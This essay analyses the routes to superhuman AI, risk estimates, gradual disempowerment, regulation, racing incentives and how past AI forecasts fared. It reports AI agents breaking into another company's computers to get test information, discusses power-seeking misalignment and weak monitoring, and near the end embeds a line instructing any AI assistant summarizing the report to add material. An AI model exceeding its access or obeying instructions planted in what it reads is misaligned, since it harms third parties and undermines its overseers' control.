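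Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argues that AI systems pose risks without being in revolt. METR's finding about motive fits this view, since the agents were apparently seeking information about a test and had no grand plan. But it fits instrumental convergence just as well, because the agents gained access to another company's computers as a means to an ordinary goal. The break-in also does not fit clearly into one of the four classes. It looks like misalignment if the agents understood that OpenAI would object, and like a structural failure if it resulted mainly from how hundreds of them influenced each other.

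In October 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

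The limited capability of the models of July 2026 is reassuring, but the transition is worrying because all four of Genewein's paths lead to more capable systems. Any safety that comes from limited capability is therefore temporary.

### Losing influence without hostile AI

People could also lose control of their societies even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people well off.

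If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work and half the country's workers go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue while the strike lasts. If taxes on AI profits have replaced most of that money and taxes on work supply only 5% of revenue, it loses 2.5% in the same strike. The workers still have the same legal rights, but much less power to put pressure on the government.

Competition drives the loss of human influence. A company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and a general who insists on human decisions may respond too slowly. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to weaken resistance in others. For instance, companies that grow rich from AI can spend money on politics and media and win policies that favour more automation. They argue that the loss of influence could eventually become effectively irreversible.

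There are good objections. People would keep their votes, and they could own shares in AI companies and use AI advisers to protect their interests. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that a government can still answer to its citizens when it has income that doesn't come from their work. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and many oil states that lacked them did not develop them afterwards. Timing therefore matters, because people's influence is easier to protect while governments still depend on them. AI's modest effects on employment so far suggest there is time. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, convened a workshop on post-AGI societies in July 2025 to ground such speculation in evidence, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

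### How likely is extinction?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 that the risk of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he judged current models low-risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median answers were 5% or 10%. Expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, so these estimates are mainly evidence that the worry is widespread.

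Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy shows more clearly what such an estimate depends on. He gave a probability for each of six steps by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

- building powerful AI systems that can plan becomes possible and affordable (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build them (80%);
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%);
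- some of the misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways (65%);
- this grows until humanity permanently loses power (40%);
- the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Someone who considers the first two steps settled by 2026 would get about 10% from the same argument. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The multiplication also supports the view that the risk is overstated, because a catastrophe requires every step to happen, and halving the probability of any one step halves the result. But the argument covers only one route to disaster, and multiplying six cautious guesses can easily produce a figure that is too low.

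Some people want to stop development before it gets that far. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes preventing the development of autonomous, general AI that is smarter than people, while continuing to build powerful tools. He would do this through internationally agreed limits on computing power and strict legal liability. In the part titled *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he describes a handful of companies racing towards AGI in a society that isn't ready for it. His best argument is that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of giving it to their makers, so nobody would benefit from winning the race. But better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, a training run at the limit would achieve as much after five years as a run 243 times as large does today.

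Critics of this debate raise different objections. AI Now Institute researchers wrote in 2025 that companies presented AGI as the next step while offering "little proof" of how large that step would be. That objection is weaker now that AI has begun proving famous conjectures, although success in mathematics doesn't establish that AI will escape human control. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology leaders for claiming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. This is a fair warning about whom to trust, but it would apply equally if the danger were real.

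A Brookings article accepts that extreme risks are possible, but argues that researchers should first spend their limited resources on the more urgent harms AI is already causing, rather than on speculative dangers. Better security, incident reporting and independent testing would help with both. Hubinger's view is also closer to the sceptics' than readers might expect from his number, because he agrees that today's models pose little risk. The main disagreement is about whether safeguards will improve as fast as the systems they are meant to control.

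### Deliberate slowdown

The last bottleneck on Genewein and colleagues' list is a deliberate slowdown, which could follow accidents, misuse, public backlash, or military or political abuse of AI. One large accident could change public opinion, the law and what insurers will cover all at once, and prevent further scaling even where it was technically feasible and profitable.

Growth in the number of agents makes accidents more likely. If a million agents work every day and one agent-day in ten million ends in a serious accident, an accident happens every ten days on average. With ten times as many agents, one happens every day. If the number of agents grows tenfold a year, each agent has to become ten times safer every year to keep the number of accidents constant.

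On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Four days earlier, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal* reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. California's case looks easier to argue because the attack has already happened. If the state wins, that could still slow development indirectly by making weak safeguards expensive.

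Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. But a rule about release might do little to slow Genewein's fourth path, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

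The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to addressing this. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, effective compute would grow about 32-fold at the tenfold annual rate, and about 20-fold even at 7.5x a year.

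Genewein and colleagues also report the argument that slowing AI development could delay advances in medicine, climate science and productivity, which might also destabilize societies. They leave open whether taxes or prohibitions would work better. A tax on compute would discourage its least valuable uses first, whereas a prohibition could target the most dangerous ones if regulators could identify them. Genewein and colleagues add that regulation can steer development as well as slow it, for example through compulsory testing and incident reports.

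Competition is the main reason to doubt that a slowdown would last. Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. Each number is the value of an outcome to the first country, and the values are symmetric for the second.

| First country's choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for the first country whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. Genewein and colleagues draw on co-author Allan Dafoe's argument that this pressure also works over the long run. States that adopt technologies which increase their wealth and power tend to survive and expand, whether or not those technologies improve people's lives. A country that acts alone may also drive developers to places with weaker rules.

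The result changes if Aguirre is right that an ASI would take power from whoever built it. Winning the race might then be worth 2.5 instead of 4, and a country that expected its rival to slow down would do best to slow down too. It would still race if it expected the rival to race, so each side would need a way to check what the other was doing. Inspectors can find a gigawatt data centre much more easily than a better algorithm. An agreement could therefore limit the scaling of models more reliably than it could limit AI research that uses existing chips.

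## How the four paths combine and how fast they could lead

In the last part of the essay, "The many roads to ASI", Genewein argues that the four paths strengthen one another, and that if one stalls, commercial and geopolitical competition will move effort to the others. A limit on data centres, for example, would give developers more reason to pursue the paths that need fewer new chips. Fast progress therefore doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement.

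The paths could compound. A better model makes fewer mistakes per step, so its agents can take on longer tasks. A group of such agents can do more AI research, which may produce algorithms that let the same chips train a better model. i-SCOOP's *from agi to asi inside google deepminds roadmap to superintelligence* describes a thought experiment from the June report, in which 1,000 copies of an AGI grow tenfold a year and reach 100 million after five years. At 7.5x a year there would still be about 24 million, so the first path would supply the third with agents.

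Some of these gains also overlap. The tenfold rate already includes better algorithms, which AI now helps to develop, so multiplying it by a further speed-up from self-improvement would count some progress twice. Likewise, part of the advantage that groups of agents have over single agents probably comes from using extra compute.

As for substitution, Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may pursue new kinds of AI more intensely if scaling reaches a limit. Something similar happened in late 2024, when many researchers thought pretraining was bringing smaller gains and laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning and test-time compute. But pretraining never stopped working. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back at his March 2025 prediction that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent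 software would all keep bringing gains through 2028, which has held so far. This is good evidence that several methods can advance at once, but it doesn't show much about what would happen if one of them failed.

Developers can move effort between some paths much faster than between others. They can switch chips from training a model to running agents within hours, whereas a new kind of AI may take years of research and might not run well on existing chips. Governments may also prepare for several possibilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, reports that the research organization RAND advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold. Those options include tools for verifying international agreements, so following this advice would also leave a government better prepared to slow AI down.

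| Path | What drives it | Main bottleneck | What past data can forecast | Early sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models and more data | Spending on chips and more efficient algorithms | Good data, money and electricity | Growth in compute and falling loss, but abilities less reliably | Generated data improves models in fields where no program can check answers |
| New kinds of AI | Research into what current models do badly | Nobody knows which ideas will work | Almost nothing about inventions, though researchers can track known weaknesses | A model learns a job over months and keeps its old skills |
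| Many agents working together | Cheap inference and better coordination | Sequential work and shared mistakes | Results for small groups on particular tasks | Large groups beat single agents that use as many tokens, even on work that is hard to divide |
| AI that improves AI | Research done by AI | Chips for experiments and reliable ways to judge results | Very little, since the record covers one or two years | Algorithms improve faster and faster while the number of chips stays the same |

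Only scaling has a long enough record to forecast from, so the other three paths could speed up or fail with little warning from past trends.

### Failures that affect several paths at once

How much four paths raise the chance of reaching ASI depends on how closely their outcomes are linked. Suppose each path has a 30% chance of leading to ASI by some date. If the paths are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. If they all succeed or all fail together, the chance is only 30%.

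The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the supply of chips keeps growing, and each path has a 50% chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each path still has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 56%.

Substitution, by contrast, raises the chance that at least one path succeeds. If scaling has a 30% chance of success, and its failure would shift effort to the other three paths and raise their chances from 30% to 40% each, the chance of at least one success is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6³), or 85%. Genewein's argument is therefore strongest for a failure that affects one path and leaves the money, chips and researchers free for the others. A proof that larger transformers could not learn continually would be one example.

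A chip shortage, by contrast, would limit the size of models, the number of agents and the number of experiments that AI researchers could run. It would affect new kinds of AI least, and might even encourage designs that need less computation. But laboratories would still need large training runs to find out which designs work at scale. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the June report mentions data centres in space as one way around limits on Earth, along with the new risks they would bring, such as ozone damage and crowded orbits.

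The paths also depend on some of the same funding. If scaling disappointed investors, they might leave AI altogether instead of funding another approach. In Britain, a critical government-commissioned review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led to cuts in AI research at most universities, and researchers could not move the lost money to a better idea. Today's companies earn large revenues from existing models, so a complete collapse of funding seems less likely, although much of the spending on chips is based on expected growth.

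Evaluation is perhaps the most serious weakness the four paths share. A model that generates its own training data, a group of agents choosing between proposals, and an AI researcher testing a new method all need some way to recognize good results. Evaluation works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many results. If nobody finds a good way to judge superhuman work in law or management, all four paths could produce systems that are extraordinary at mathematics and programming without producing an ASI, which has to excel at virtually all tasks.

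### Why Genewein gives no date

Genewein gives no date for ASI. Even if all four paths stay open, the pace of progress depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. A small difference between those two rates has a large effect in the long run.

The table uses invented rates. In every row, AI multiplies the amount of research by 1.5 each year, but the effort needed for each new advance grows at a rate that differs from row to row. The rate of progress starts at 1, which is today's pace. The last column shows the decade's total progress as the number of years it would take at today's pace.

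| Yearly growth in difficulty | Pace after one year | Pace after ten years | Progress over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 0.83 | 0.16 | 4.6 years |
| 1.6x | 0.94 | 0.52 | 7.4 years |
| 1.4x | 1.07 | 2.0 | 14 years |
| 1.2x | 1.25 | 9.3 | 37 years |

If difficulty grows 1.4x a year instead of 1.6x, progress is only 14% faster after one year but almost four times as fast after ten. Current measurements cannot detect a 14% difference. METR, for example, would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. The rates could also change if a breakthrough strengthens the acceleration or if research gets harder faster as projects grow.

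A single forecast date can also mislead when the likely outcomes are so far apart. Suppose there is a 45% chance that ASI arrives by 2032, a 45% chance that it arrives after 2050 or never, and a 10% chance spread evenly over the years between. The median is 2041, but the chance of ASI arriving that year is below 1%. Someone who planned for 2041 would be badly prepared for either of the likelier outcomes. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues say that a mean or median forecast may not be very informative for decisions.

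They think that growth in effective compute could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods might equally reach their natural limits by then. They do not name a year, but they instruct any AI assistant that summarizes their report to add the latest developments on each path and a new estimate of how much each bottleneck matters.

### Forecasts that do give dates

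The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organization, gives much more definite answers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI good enough at research that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even that system could fall short of ASI if a large group of experts still outperformed it.

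Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure they use. They project a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 by extending in a straight line the recent improvements in AI's research judgement, which they call research taste. Extending Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much AI helps gives mid-2028.

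The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely heavily on information from one company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate the benefits of AI, or its recent progress turns out to be unusual, several of the forecasts will be wrong at once. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reports may be too optimistic. They also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

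Their own model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Before METR's result, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a study like METR's reports such a speed-up 80% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. A 4% prior chance then rises to 25%, a big change but still far from certainty. The model's original estimate may have been too low, and Lifland and colleagues are looking for the reason. Either way, it's risky to trust the model's later dates when it gave such a low probability to the speed-up METR reported.

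This forecast differs from Genewein's position mainly in its assumption about the fourth path. Lifland and colleagues expect the recent trend in AI research to continue or strengthen, whereas Genewein's argument still works if self-improvement soon levels off. Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic has since delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, while OpenAI called for a slower pace without committing to specific measures. A delay of weeks would hardly affect a forecast for 2027, but a coordinated pause could make the forecast irrelevant.

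Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). At Genewein's rate of tenfold a year, effective compute would grow about 100-fold in two years. A date of 2028 assumes that this growth and faster research are enough to close the remaining gaps in ability. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much ability each increase in compute brings.

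At the other extreme, a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000 in *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*. The sceptic points out that prominent researchers such as Hassabis emphasize fundamental research more than scaling. Genewein and colleagues also think AGI needs more than the current recipe, but they note that large research communities are already working on the missing parts. To forecast odds this low, the sceptic must be nearly certain that all these efforts will fail for nine years. The AI results of 2026 make that hard to justify, even for someone who thinks AGI is unlikely by the end of 2035.

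The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues gives a more moderate view. The AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. The 69-year gap shows how much the wording of the question affects the forecast. Both questions include physical work, while the June report excludes robotics forecasts.

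### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, made the largest errors, while AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

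Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Over 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median estimate was about 2054.

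Forecasts of task length show the same error. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts for the end of 2026 ranged from 3 hours among the public to 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Models reached 3 hours in April. Superforecasters predicted slightly faster progress than experts here, so their poor overall record doesn't apply to every subject.

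These errors have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. His forecasts became more accurate once he corrected this at the end of 2025. A forecaster who now assumes that the fast trend will continue has already made the correction, and choosing an even earlier date because past forecasts were too slow would count the same evidence twice.

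The accuracy of forecasts also depends on what people were predicting. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Predictions that AI would soon replace people have often been too early. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions, and four were wrong, including that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is small, and it probably favours exaggerated predictions because the site chooses the "loudest" ones.

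Older examples point the same way. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that didn't happen until 1997. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Both predictions appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). It lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it cannot show how often people were right.

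Even the same forecasters have revised their dates in both directions, though for different milestones. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median from 2028 to around 2030 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). In April 2026, he moved his date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's November forecast was earlier still.

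Todd's results are therefore a good reason to expect faster progress on mathematics and programming tests than most people expected in 2025. They are weaker evidence about when ASI will arrive, because the definition of ASI includes many tasks that no benchmark covers.
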